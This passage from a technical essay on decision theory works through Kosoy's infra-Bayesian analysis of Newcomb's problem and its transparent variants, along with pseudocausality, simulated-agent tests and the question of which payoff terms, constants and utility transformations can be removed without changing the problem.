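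Kosoy originally sent any agent that proved the predictor wrong to a state of infinite utility, called Nirvana. An agent that plans for the worst case ignores the possibility of reaching it, so it acts as if every prediction will be right. She told Filan that this fits the evidence, since nobody playing against a good predictor ever sees a prediction fail. She later replaced the infinite reward with an empty set of possibilities, whose minimum utility is infinite by convention.

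A critic on the forum found it artificial to give some outcomes infinite utility only so that the agent will ignore them. The critic argued that the modeller might as well cross those outcomes out by hand, and that the theory's answer then reflects only what the modeller put in. Another reader thought the procedure was just EDT with zero probability on wrong predictions. In the opaque version, the two do give the same result.

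The two come apart in counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $100. On tails it gives you $10,000 if and only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. An EDT agent that sees heads keeps its $100, and so does a CDT agent. With $10,000 rescaled to 0, nothing to 0.990 and a loss of $100 to 1, the infra-Bayesian sums are:

- an agent that pays: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 if the guess is "pays". If the guess is "refuses", heads brings a contradiction and tails brings nothing, which gives 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495. The worst case is 0.5.
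- an agent that refuses: 0.990 if the guess is "refuses". If the guess is "pays", heads brings a contradiction and tails brings $10,000, which gives 0. The worst case is 0.990.

So the agent pays. It also differs from EDT in "XOR blackmail". Your house has a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether you have termites and can predict you sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either you have termites or you will pay, but not both. EDT pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. An infra-Bayesian agent refuses, because its worst-case loss (in millions of dollars) is 0.01 if it refuses and 0.01099 if it pays, since paying only makes the letter more likely to come.

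### Results for the transparent version

The method works under the empty-box rule. The rebel two-boxes on a full box and one-boxes on an empty one. If the predictor guesses this policy correctly, the rebel wins $1,001,000, which counts as a loss of 0. Any other guess ends in a contradiction, because the rebel sees a box on which it acts differently from the guessed policy. The rebel's worst-case loss is therefore 0, compared with 0.001 for always one-boxing and 1 for the other two policies. The learner arrives at the rebel's policy, which is also UDT's answer.

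It fails under the full-box rule with a perfect predictor. The table shows the loss for each policy under each guess, and a dash marks a contradiction.

| Agent's policy | Guess: always one-box (box full) | Guess: conformist (box full) | Guess: always two-box (box empty) | Guess: rebel (box empty) | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always one-box | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Always two-box | – | – | 0.999 | – | 0.999 |
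| Conformist | 0 | 0 | 0.999 | – | 0.999 |
| Rebel | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |

The conformist's and the committed two-boxer's policies tie for best in the agent's model, at 0.999. In the problem itself, the conformist's and the committed one-boxer's policies are best, with a loss of 0.

The problem arises when the predictor guesses wrong and nothing in the round reveals the error. Suppose a predictor mistakes a conformist for a committed two-boxer and leaves Box B empty. The conformist sees the empty box and takes both, as predicted. The predictor was wrong about what the conformist would do if Box B were full, but the box was empty, so nothing contradicted the guess. An agent that plans for the worst has to allow for this in every round, so it learns to expect an empty box and has no reason to care what it would do with a full one. If the agent happens to be a conformist, a real predictor will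 fill the box and the agent will do very well, but nothing in the agent's model favours that policy over always two-boxing.

Parfit's hitchhiker fails in the same way if the driver is perfect. A driver who wrongly thinks you won't pay leaves you in the desert, and you never reach the city to prove her wrong.

### What noise repairs

Suppose the predictor sometimes fills the box for someone who would two-box on seeing it full, with the same probability e as in the earlier noisy rule. If the predictor takes a conformist for a two-boxer, the conformist sees a full box with probability e. The conformist then one-boxes, which contradicts the guess, and that share of the probability disappears.

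In a single round this isn't quite enough. The losses are now 0 for $1,001,000, 0.000999 for $1,000,000, 0.999001 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing. The conformist's worst-case loss is (1 − e) × 0.999001. The committed two-boxer has the same worst-case loss, because in the lucky share e of cases the two-boxer wins $1,001,000, which has a loss of 0.

If a predictor guesses "two-boxer" in all n rounds, its probability is multiplied by (1 − e)ⁿ against a conformist, for whom the guess is wrong, but is unchanged against a real two-boxer. Over many rounds, the two-boxer's average loss therefore stays at (1 − e) × 0.999001, while the conformist's falls towards 0.000999. This is the loss of someone who wins the million every time, and no policy can do better in the noisy problem.

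The fall can be slow. The worst predictor for a conformist may guess wrongly in m of the rounds and correctly in the rest, which gives an average loss of

(1 − e)ᵐ × [0.999001m + 0.000999(n − m)] / n.

For e = 0.01 and the worst m at each length, the conformist's figure is 0.979 after two rounds, 0.366 after 100, 0.037 after 1,000 and 0.004 after 10,000. A predictor that guesses correctly every time is the worst case for the conformist only from 98,901 rounds on. The conformist's figure is lower, and therefore better, than the two-boxer's 0.989 from the second round on, but only a very patient agent has a worst-case estimate close to what it will actually win.

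The tie in the single round also depends on where the loss scale starts. Replacing every loss L with 0.1 + 0.9L would not affect how policies compare in an ordinary expected-utility calculation, but here it breaks the tie. With e = 0.01, the two-boxer's worst case becomes 0.9901 and the conformist's 0.9891. This happens because a contradiction always counts as a loss of exactly 0, so adding a constant to the losses of the real outcomes makes contradictions relatively better. Adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's payoffs earlier in this account was harmless because the probabilities added up to 1. Here a modeller has to check whether they still do before adding or dropping a constant.

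The kind of mistake the predictor makes also matters. Suppose it sometimes leaves the box empty for a would-be one-boxer but never fills it for a would-be two-boxer. A conformist who is predicted to two-box still sees an empty box every time and never contradicts the prediction, so the failure remains. The repair works only if someone who would take both boxes has some chance of seeing the million.

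Kosoy described two ways to get the same effect when the predictor itself is perfect. One is to give the impossible observations infinitesimal probabilities, which complicates the mathematics a great deal. The other is to have the agent occasionally act at random. Filan couldn't see how this would help, because a committed two-boxer who randomly takes one box after seeing it empty still hasn't seen a full one. Kosoy answered that the method works if the predictor first guesses which act the agent intends, a biased coin then decides whether the agent does the opposite, and the box's contents depend on both the guess and the coin. Even an agent predicted to two-box then has some probability of seeing a full box. Learning agents need some random exploration anyway, which favours the second method, but Kosoy called both "a little hacky".

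### Pseudocausality

The condition that separates the exact full-box rule from the other versions is pseudocausality. For a policy π, let C(π) be the set of all records in which every act is the one π would have chosen, whatever the observations were. Let supp(νπ) be the set of records that have positive probability when an agent with policy π plays the problem ν. Then ν is **pseudocausal** if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

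if supp(νπ) ⊆ C(π*), then π is optimal too.

In other words, if an agent's policy makes the same choices as π* in every situation the agent has some chance of facing, that policy must do as well as π*.

The exact full-box rule has two optimal policies, and both fail the test.

- Let π* be "always one-box". The rebel has only one possible record: it sees an empty box, takes it alone and gets nothing. A committed one-boxer would also have taken the empty box alone. The rebel's record is therefore in C(π*), but the rebel's policy isn't optimal.
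- Let π* be the conformist's policy. A committed two-boxer has only one possible record: it sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. The conformist would have done the same, and again the two-boxer's policy isn't optimal.

Under the empty-box rule, only the rebel's policy is optimal. A committed one-boxer sees a full box and leaves Box A, which the rebel would take. The conformist and the committed two-boxer see an empty box and take both, whereas the rebel would take only Box B. All three therefore act differently from the rebel in the situation they face, so the condition holds. The noisy full-box rule also meets the condition, because the noise gives a two-boxer a positive chance of seeing the million and taking both boxes, which neither optimal policy would do.

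The theorem concerns an agent that plays for ever and discounts the loss in round k by a factor γᵏ, with γ below 1. The total is

L_γ = (1 − γ) × Σₖ γᵏ × (loss in round k).

If ν is pseudocausal, the lowest worst-case loss in the agent's model approaches the lowest expected loss in the problem as γ approaches 1. Any family of policies that becomes optimal for the model in this limit also becomes optimal for the problem.

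The first half of the proof shows that the worst-case loss is at least the policy's true loss. One of the predictor's possible guesses is always the agent's real policy, and that guess gives the true loss without ever leading to a contradiction. For the second half, suppose the agent follows π* in every round. By pseudocausality, any guess that would give it more than the optimal loss must have some chance of ending in a contradiction. There are finitely many guesses, so each round with such a guess leaves at most some fixed fraction c < 1 of the probability, and m such rounds leave at most cᵐ. If m is small, these rounds have little effect on a patient agent's average loss. If m is large, the remaining probability is too small for the loss to matter.

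This result concerns what the best policies in the model achieve, and leaves open whether a practical algorithm can find them. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the general guarantees anyone can currently prove for infra-Bayesian learners are "pretty weak", though its author thinks the theory may bring us closer to an answer.

### Should an agent be expected to succeed in the exact case?

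Kosoy replies that this may not count as a failure. Everybody in this debate needs a fairness condition, since one can always invent a problem that punishes a particular kind of agent. Yudkowsky considers Newcomb's problem fair because the outcome depends on what you do, not on the algorithm that led you to do it. Kosoy proposed to Filan the slightly stricter condition that the environment may not punish you for what you would do in a situation that has probability zero. She called such a situation "not even a real counterfactual, in some sense", but wasn't sure that the condition was good enough.

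Kosoy later gave a reason for it based on learning. If a learner observes something that one of its hypotheses rules out, it should drop that hypothesis and act on the rest. A fully updateless agent is supposed to keep to its original plan even after such an observation. Kosoy thought this took updatelessness too far, and she preferred giving up some consistency between plans and acts to giving up learning.

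The critic who had called the infinite utility artificial wasn't satisfied, and expected a learning agent to reach the right answer despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspected that an impossibility theorem ruled this out.

Kosoy explains why a two-boxer might never correct itself, but she doesn't show that one-boxing on a full box is hard to learn. A committed one-boxer sees a full box in every round, and nothing impossible ever happens to it. An agent could try each of the four policies for a hundred rounds and then keep whichever paid best. If the predictor tracks the agent's current policy, the agent finds the million under two of the four policies and ends up with one of those. Kosoy knows that such methods exist, but dismisses them as blind trial and error. She wants an agent that exploits regularities in its world, and a predictor is one such regularity. That is a reasonable goal, but it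 makes pseudocausality a limit on one way of modelling predictors and a weaker candidate for a general test of fairness.

Kosoy then qualified the claim. In her related theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent that repeatedly plays the exact full-box game would one-box, so pseudocausality isn't the right condition for that theory. The physicalist agent can still differ from UDT in other games. In one, you press one of two buttons and then face a predictor that fills Box B only if you would one-box whichever button you had pressed. UDT one-boxes, but the physicalist agent may two-box because it doesn't regard someone who pressed the other button as itself, and so has no settled view of what that person would do.

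Demski's observation calibration also concerns observations of probability zero, but it allows the exact full-box problem. Kosoy's pseudocausality excludes the problem because a two-boxer's payoff depends on what it would do in front of a full box that it never sees. Demski's condition poses no difficulty when choosing a policy for an agent that already knows the rules, but there is more reason to accept Kosoy's if the agent is meant to learn the rules from experience.

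### A test with simulated agents

Aryal and colleagues wrote a working infra-Bayesian agent and tried it on Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The agent may randomise, one-boxing with probability p. A predictor of accuracy α, which ranged from 0.5 (pure guessing) to 1, reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability

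q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

At α = 1 this is Aaronson's rule.

The expected reward is $10 times q, plus $1 whenever the agent takes both boxes:

10q + (1 − p) = p(20α − 11) + 11 − 10α.

The coefficient of p is zero at α = 0.55. The agent should always one-box if α is higher, which earns 10α dollars on average, and always two-box if α is lower, which earns 11 − 10α dollars on average. The threshold is higher than the 0.5005 for the traditional prizes because the small prize here is a tenth of the large one instead of a thousandth.

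As the formula requires, the simulated agent one-boxed when the accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below. It earned the best available reward at every accuracy, with results averaged over 1,000 episodes for each. Aryal and colleagues conclude that the agent picks the right act for the right reason, though they accept that an EDT agent would also one-box.

The test is weak evidence about learning, because the programmers gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, and they say there was nothing for it to learn. The agent calculated the expected reward of each policy on a grid of values of p and chose the policy with the largest, so the result shows that the program does this calculation correctly. The opaque version is also an easy test for a learner. According to Kosoy, almost any reasonable learning algorithm comes to one-box if it plays the opaque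 game repeatedly against a predictor that foresees its actual choices, because it finds that one-boxing earns more. Ordinary learners fail on problems like counterfactual mugging, where the reward depends on what the agent would have done in a branch that didn't happen.

The program handles only single-step problems, which excludes the transparent version, where the agent sees the box before choosing. Aryal and colleagues list multi-step problems as future work. A trial of the noisy full-box rule would be more informative than the one they ran, because the theory makes a specific prediction for that rule, that the conformist's policy should outperform always two-boxing as the number of rounds grows.

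Another of their experiments did involve learning, and it shows how much an agent can lose by planning for the worst. The agent chose repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the other. In "risky" worlds, the machine that paid out more often also had a small chance of costing the player 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while a Bayesian agent did. The experiment measured regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best policy for the world it is in. When 99 percent of worlds were risky and the Bayesian believed that 1 percent were, the Bayesian's median regret was about 610 and the infra-Bayesian's was 9.6. When 1 percent of worlds were risky and the Bayesian knew it, the Bayesian's median regret was 0.4 and the infra-Bayesian's was 39.6.

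## Which payoff terms can be removed without changing the problem

The two amounts that add up to each payoff in Newcomb's table can be written as a formula. Let T be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if it takes only Box B. Let F be 1 if Box B is full and 0 if it is empty. Then

payoff = 1,000 × T + 1,000,000 × F.

Sjölander writes the payoff in the same form, with letters for the two prizes. The million is a prediction-only term because it depends on the predictor's guess, not on the act.

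People often simplify a decision by ignoring whatever it can't affect. If your rent would be the same in either of two jobs, you can leave it out when you compare them. Some decision theories treat the million in Box B the same way, because it is already there or not there when you choose. Others don't, so leaving it out before comparing the theories assumes that the first group is right.

Because the payoff is a plain sum, an agent's average winnings depend on how often it takes both boxes and how often Box B is full, but not on how often the two happen together. Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, works out the opaque case for someone who one-boxes with probability p, under his rule that the predictor fills Box B with the same probability. The expected payoff is

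1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)²,

which simplifies to 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p). The million contributes the first part and the thousand contributes the second. If p is one half, the average is $500,500, and it would be the same if the predictor could foresee every toss of the chooser's coin.

### What each theory does with the million

Under CDT, the probability that Box B is full is the same for one-boxing and two-boxing, so the million cancels when the two acts are compared, whether the box is opaque or transparent.

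EDT lets the probability of a full box vary with the act. While Box B is opaque, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × P(full | one-box), and two-boxing is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000 × P(full | two-box). An EDT agent therefore one-boxes if

P(full | one-box) − P(full | two-box) > 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001.

Sjölander shows that, for prizes of any size, the difference must exceed the small prize divided by the large one. If the predictor is right with probability p about both kinds of chooser, the difference is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which gives the threshold of 0.5005. The condition also applies to predictors that are more accurate about one kind of chooser than the other. If a predictor fills Box B for 2 percent of one-boxers and 1 percent of two-boxers, it is wrong about nearly every one-boxer, but EDT still recommends one-boxing because its expected payoff is $20,000, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing.

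Nozick didn't think such a low threshold matched people's opinions. Neal reports that Nozick presumed everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time. EDT's expected payoffs at that accuracy are $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing. Neal recommends two-boxing in this case but expects that many people would take one box.

When an EDT agent can see that Box B is full, it assigns probability 1 to the box being full whether it takes one box or both. The million therefore cancels for EDT as it does for CDT, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. As the earlier example with imperfect eyesight showed, this requires the agent to be very sure of what it sees.

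Theories that rank policies average each term over everything the agent might see. For the full-box rule and a predictor that errs 1 percent of the time in each direction, the totals in UDT's table split as follows:

| Policy | Average from Box A | Average from Box B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always one-box | $0 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Conformist | $10 | $990,000 | $990,010 |
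| Rebel | $10 | $10,000 | $10,010 |

The million doesn't cancel here, because the chance of a full box is 0.99 under two of the policies and 0.01 under the other two. It cancels only between policies that the predictor treats alike. For example, the conformist and the committed one-boxer both average $990,000 from Box B, so they differ only in how much they get from the $10 in Box A. If the predictor ignored policies and tossed a coin, the million would cancel between all policies, and always two-boxing would have the highest average payoff. Sjölander's formula for ranking decision theories also keeps both terms, and the million drops out only if the agent's theory has no effect on the prediction.

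FDT keeps the million for a similar reason, since the output that the agent chooses affects the prediction as well as the act.

The next table shows how much the million adds to the case for one-boxing. Both columns assume a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, and the transparent column uses the full-box rule.

| Theory | Box B opaque | Box B transparent and full |
| --- | --- | --- |
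| CDT | $0 | $0 |
| EDT | $980,000 | $0 |
| FDT | $980,000 | $980,000 |
| UDT | $980,000 | $980,000 |

The only payoff that favors two-boxing is the thousand, which adds at most $1,000. So each theory's answer depends on whether its calculation includes the million.

### Deleting one term and keeping the other

If a modeller deletes the million because it is "unrelated to the choice", two-boxing pays $1,000, one-boxing pays nothing, and every theory recommends two-boxing. Even UDT does, because always two-boxing has the largest figure in the Box A column. The theories agree only because the modeller has already applied CDT's view of what a choice can change, so their agreement is not evidence for two-boxing.

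The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* sets out a serious argument for the deletion on behalf of two-boxers. You will get whatever is in the closed box, and your choice only settles whether you also get the thousand. The chapter supports this with a story about a friend who helped to prepare the boxes and can signal which choice is better for you. She will tell you to take both boxes whether the closed box is empty or full, so you can follow her advice without looking at the signal, or even if there is no such friend.

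The friend's advice compares two acts with the contents of the box held fixed, which is how CDT compares them. EDT gives different advice when Box B is opaque, but the same advice once it is transparent, because you then know everything she knows. FDT and UDT still give different advice, because their recommendations depend on what the box would have contained if you were disposed to choose differently, which she has no reason to consider. A two-boxer can reasonably use her advice to argue against counting the million, but that argument only makes sense if the million is in the model.

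Schwarz defends two-boxing in the transparent problem while keeping the million-dollar payoff in it. He says that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, and he grants in the same passage that almost everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up with a million dollars. Readers can therefore see what he is setting aside and decide whether they agree.

One-boxers can also simplify the problem in their own favour. The forum post *Ordinary and unordinary decision theory* recommends ignoring useless information and solving the smallest description of a problem you can find. For the opaque problem with a perfect predictor, this description is two acts with fixed payoffs, the million for one-boxing and the thousand for two-boxing, so the choice is obvious. The post treats everything else in Newcomb's story as mathematically irrelevant.

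This description includes no states, such as a box being full or empty before you choose, so nobody can state the dominance argument, and CDT has no causal information to work with. According to the post, CDT therefore can't be used on the problem as described. A two-boxer will answer that the disagreement was entirely about the missing information.

The same post doesn't extend its simple description to transparent boxes. According to the post, a perfect predictor can't put the million in front of anyone who is able to take both boxes, even if that person would choose not to. This is stricter than the full-box rule, which depends only on what you would do. One commenter replied that if your set of acts includes one you can't perform, you have written down the wrong set.

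Suppose instead that we delete the thousand and keep the million, so that Box A is empty and the payoff is 1,000,000 × F. CDT is now indifferent between the two acts, and so is EDT once the agent has seen Box B. EDT in the opaque problem, and FDT and UDT in both the opaque and transparent problems, recommend one-boxing if the predictor is any better than chance. Every theory now permits one-boxing, so the only remaining dispute is whether an agent may break a tie as it likes. The payoff therefore needs both terms for the theories to conflict.

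### The same deletion in game theory

Game theorists have a good reason to remove terms like the million. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, show how to split any finite game into three components. One is the "nonstrategic" component, which *Decomposition of games* (2019) describes as a game in which each player's payoff depends only on what the other players do. Adding or removing such a component doesn't change any player's gain from switching strategies, so it doesn't change the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone.

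Altering a game's nonstrategic component does change how good the equilibria are. Candogan and colleagues show that you can make a game's equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, by altering only this component.

In a prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's prizes, each of two players gets $1,000 for defecting and $1,000,000 if the other player cooperates. If both defect, they get $1,000 each, although they could have had $1,000,000 each by cooperating. If the million is removed, both players still defect, so the equilibrium is the same, but there is no longer a dilemma because neither player could get more than $1,000.

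So you can remove the million if you only want to find the equilibria, but not if you want to know whether the players could have done better or whether one player's choice is evidence about the other's. Both questions arise in Newcomb's problem.

### A test for removable terms

Let K be some amount of money in the payoff, possibly a random one, and let x be what the agent has observed. Everyone can drop K if all of these hold:

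- E[K | a, x] is the same for every act a, so that EDT can ignore it;
- E[K | do(a), x] is the same for every act a, so that CDT can ignore it;
- E[K | π] is the same for every policy π, so that theories that rank policies can ignore it.

The same condition must hold for each output that FDT considers. Under each theory, the term then adds the same number to every option, so no ranking changes. An amount meets the condition if it doesn't depend on the act, the prediction or the policy. The clearest case is a fixed fee that every player receives. A prize of $50 if it rains tomorrow also meets the condition, provided the weather has no connection with the agent or the predictor.

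A payoff term can't be removed if it is correlated with the agent's choice, even if the choice has no effect on it. Suppose that a sealed envelope contains $5,000 for people with a certain inherited trait, and that 60 percent of one-boxers have the trait but only 40 percent of two-boxers do, even among people who see a full Box B. The choice doesn't affect what is in the envelope, so the envelope makes no difference to what CDT recommends. Under EDT, the envelope's expected value is $3,000 for one-boxing and $2,000 for two-boxing. The $1,000 difference equals the contents of Box A, so an EDT agent that would otherwise have taken both boxes is now indifferent. This is the smoking lesion problem with money in place of cancer. The tickle defence might remove the correlation, but the envelope has to stay in the model until someone shows that it does.

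A payoff term can average out to the same amount under every policy and still affect how CDT compares acts. Suppose we add two terms to the opaque problem with a perfect predictor: a $5,000 bonus for taking both boxes and a $5,000 fine for anyone predicted to take both. Two-boxers get the bonus and pay the fine, while one-boxers do neither, so the terms add up to zero under either policy and a theory that ranks policies can drop them. CDT can't drop them, because the predictor has already decided whether to impose the fine by the time the agent chooses. The fine is then the same for both acts, but only two-boxing earns the bonus, so its advantage rises from $1,000 to $6,000.

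That package only strengthens a preference that CDT already had, but reversing it changes CDT's choice. The reversed package charges $2,000 for taking both boxes and pays $2,000 to anyone the predictor expects to take both, so it is again worth nothing under either policy. CDT treats the compensation as fixed and counts only the charge, which makes two-boxing worth $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000 relative to one-boxing. The CDT agent therefore takes one box, and the predictor foresees this. Adding the package raises the agent's winnings from $1,000 to $1,000,000, so it can't be left out just because it adds up to zero under either policy.

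When Box B is transparent, EDT responds to the charge as well, because an agent that can see the box knows whether it is getting the compensation. The predictor needs a tiny error rate here so that EDT can evaluate both acts. If the box is full, an EDT agent compares $1,000,000 for taking only Box B with $1,001,000 − $2,000 = $999,000 for taking both. If it is empty, the agent compares the $2,000 compensation for taking only Box B with $1,000 + $2,000 − $2,000 = $1,000 for taking both, so it takes only Box B in either case.

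The package also stops being neutral between policies in the transparent problem. Under the full-box rule with a perfect predictor, the rebel finds Box B empty and collects $2,000 for having been expected to two-box on a full box. It then takes only the empty box, so it never pays the charge. The package still nets to zero for the other three policies.

Mistakes by the predictor have a similar effect when Box B is opaque. With a 1 percent error rate, a two-boxer always pays the $2,000 and gets it back 99 percent of the time, so they lose $20 on average. A one-boxer gains $20 on average because the predictor mistakes them for a two-boxer 1 percent of the time. The same test applies to spite, side bets and anything else someone proposes to add to the boxes or leave out.

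### Why constants should go too

A constant added to every payoff passes the test, but removing it changes how the payoffs compare as percentages. Suppose that every player gets $1,000,000 just for turning up. With a perfect predictor, a one-boxer now leaves with $2,000,000 and a two-boxer with $1,001,000. The difference is still $999,000, and every theory recommends what it did before. But the two-boxer now earns about 50 percent as much as the one-boxer, up from 0.1 percent. Anyone who compared the theories by percentages would conclude that two-boxing had become far less costly, although the only change was a fee paid to everyone.

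The fee doesn't change the loss given by the learning model's formula, (best − w) / (best − worst), because it appears in every amount and cancels in both subtractions. Adding a constant to every payoff normally doesn't change the choice, but it can in the learning model, because the model's probabilities can add up to less than 1.

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the rankings either. Dividing by 1,000 turns the payoff into T + 1,000 × F. Once the constants and the scale are removed, only the ratio between the prizes matters. EDT's threshold for the opaque problem depends only on this ratio. For example, it rises to 0.505 if the large prize is a hundred times the small one.

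All of this assumes that utility is proportional to money, an assumption Neal calls a convenience. Without it, a constant such as the money you already have can change what you should do.

Suppose that your utility is the natural logarithm of your total wealth. This is a common way to represent the idea that an extra dollar means less to you the more you have. If you start with $10,000 and the predictor is right with probability p, the values for EDT in the opaque problem are

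- one-boxing: p × ln(1,010,000) + (1 − p) × ln(10,000);
- two-boxing: (1 − p) × ln(1,011,000) + p × ln(11,000).

Subtracting ln(10,000) from everything leaves p × ln(101) for one-boxing and (1 − p) × ln(101.1) + p × ln(1.1) for two-boxing. These are equal when

p = ln(101.1) / (ln(101) + ln(101.1) − ln(1.1)) = 4.6161 / 9.1359 ≈ 0.505.

The threshold has moved from 0.5005 to about 0.505. With utility proportional to money, you would get the same threshold by cutting the million in Box B to about $95,000. The effect is much larger for someone with less money:

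| Wealth before the game | Accuracy at which EDT is indifferent |
| --- | --- |
| $100 | 0.575 |
| $1,000 | 0.526 |
| $10,000 | 0.505 |
| $100,000 | 0.501 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.5005 |

With logarithmic utility, a predictor that is right 55 percent of the time would lead an EDT agent with $1,000 to one-box and an EDT agent with $100 to two-box. As the agent's wealth approaches zero, the accuracy needed to justify one-boxing approaches 100 percent, because the utility of ending up with nothing is minus infinity. So a model can't leave out a player's savings just because they are the same whatever the player does. It has to convert total wealth into utility before removing any constants.

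Logarithmic utility also breaks the additive split. With $10,000 of prior wealth, the thousand in Box A adds 0.0953 to your utility if Box B is empty and only 0.00099 if it is full. CDT still recommends two-boxing, because both numbers are positive. But the expected gain from two-boxing depends on the probability that Box B is full, so Box B's contents no longer cancel completely.

In the transparent problem, the change has the opposite effect. Under the full-box rule with equal error rates, a conformist does better than a committed two-boxer if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.50025 when utility is proportional to money. With logarithmic utility and $10,000 of prior wealth, the threshold falls to about 0.50005. The conformist gives up the thousand only when Box B is full, so that the thousand would add very little utility, and still takes it when Box B is empty. Someone who one-boxes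 on an opaque box gives up the thousand even when Box B is empty and the money would be most useful.

The blog post *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory* points out that a risk-averse person would prefer a certain $1,000 to a 0.001 chance of $1,000,000. For a person with $10,000 and logarithmic utility, the certain $1,000 is worth about twenty times as much as that chance. The post adds that real people tend to give too much weight to small chances of extreme outcomes, which makes the chance of $1,000,000 more attractive to them.

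If utility isn't proportional to money, Neal suggests adjusting the prizes until the ratios between the differences in utility are right again. This works, but for the same person, with a million still in Box B, Box A would have to hold about $46 when Box B is empty and about $4,672 when it is full. If you could see into Box A, as you can in many versions of the opaque problem, you would know what was in Box B. The simplest solution is the usual one, which is to treat the dollar figures as utilities.

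### Whether utilities matter at all

Some writers go further and say that the players' utilities have nothing to do with the paradox. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. Let y be your choice and g the predictor's guess. A chooser they call Fearful assumes that

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y),

where the predictor fixes P(g | y), its accuracy, and you set P(y). A chooser they call Realist assumes that

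P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g),

where you set P(y) and the predictor sets P(g), each without regard to the other. Fearful should one-box and Realist should two-box.

Wolpert and Benford prove that the two sets of assumptions can't be combined. Suppose the predictor is right with the same probability, above one half, whichever choice you make. Then your choice can be independent of the predictor's guess only if you are certain to choose one particular way, but Realist assumes you can choose with any probability. They conclude that Newcomb's story doesn't specify which game you are playing, and that the paradox disappears once you specify it. A later version of the paper, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), adds that your utility function and the predictor's are irrelevant, since neither appears in the proof.

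The proof is about probabilities, so it holds whatever the prizes are, but it may not resolve the paradox. Neal objects that Realist's assumption discards the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. A two-boxer doesn't need that assumption, because CDT requires only that the choice has no effect on the guess, and the two can still be statistically related.

Suppose that half of all players one-box and that the predictor is correct for 99 percent of each group. Then 49.5 percent of players one-box with Box B full, 0.5 percent one-box with it empty, 0.5 percent two-box with it full, and 49.5 percent two-box with it empty. Under EDT, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. CDT uses the overall chance of a full box, one half, so the expected payoffs are $500,000 and $501,000. The theories disagree even though they use the same probabilities,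 so specifying the probabilities doesn't settle which choice is better.

The prizes also determine whether there is a conflict to resolve. If Box A held $2,000,000, both Fearful and Realist would take both boxes. If it held nothing, Realist wouldn't care. They make opposite recommendations only if Box A holds something and the predictor's accuracy α satisfies

2α − 1 > (small prize) / (large prize).

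The later version says that Fearful should one-box if the predictor is "accurate enough", and this condition gives the required accuracy. Both versions also assume, for simplicity, that utility is proportional to money.

The predictor's utility is irrelevant only because the problem already fixes the rule for filling Box B. The later version mentions that some writers treat the predictor as an opponent whose utility is the negative of yours. If such an opponent were free to choose, it would never put a million dollars in the box. You could not win the million, so every theory would recommend taking the thousand.

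The prizes matter again in a footnote to the 2010 version, where Wolpert and Benford imagine that you first choose which of the two games to play and then make your choice within it. With a perfect predictor, Fearful's game is worth $1,000,000 if you one-box. Realist's game is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × P(full) if you two-box. You should therefore choose Realist's game only if the probability of a full box is above 0.999. That threshold comes entirely from the prizes, and it changes with the utility function. With logarithmic utility and $10,000 of prior wealth, it would be about 0.9998.

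## Side payoffs and rewards for a way of reasoning

An agent may care about more than the money in the boxes. They might enjoy proving the predictor wrong, worry about their reputation, expect to play again, or use what they see in Box B to place a bet. Modellers usually exclude these outside payoffs, along with prizes for reasoning in a particular way, such as a million dollars for anyone who doesn't follow functional decision theory (FDT). Unlike an outside payoff, such a prize gives the agent no extra reason to prefer one act, because it is the same whatever they do.

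### Pleasure in proving the predictor wrong

Suppose you get satisfaction worth s dollars from acting against the prediction indicated by Box B's contents, either by taking both boxes when Box B is full or by leaving Box A when Box B is empty. This payoff depends on the prediction and the act together, so the total is no longer the sum of one amount set by the prediction and another set by the act.

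A CDT or EDT agent that sees an empty Box B now compares $1,000 for taking both boxes with s for taking only the empty one, so it leaves Box A if s is more than $1,000. It still takes both boxes when Box B is full, which makes it the rebel. Under the full-box rule with a 1 percent error rate, its average winnings fall from $11,000 to $10,010, but it gains the satisfaction valued at s when it leaves Box A.

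A UDT agent with the same taste still one-boxes on a full Box B unless s is above about $989,900. Always one-boxing is worth $990,000 + 0.01s to it, while the rebel's policy is worth $10,010 + s.

When Box B is opaque, the taste has no effect on EDT, because the predictor is equally likely to be wrong about either act. But it can leave CDT without a stable answer. If q is the probability that Box B is full, two-boxing is better for a CDT agent by

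1,000 + s(2q − 1).

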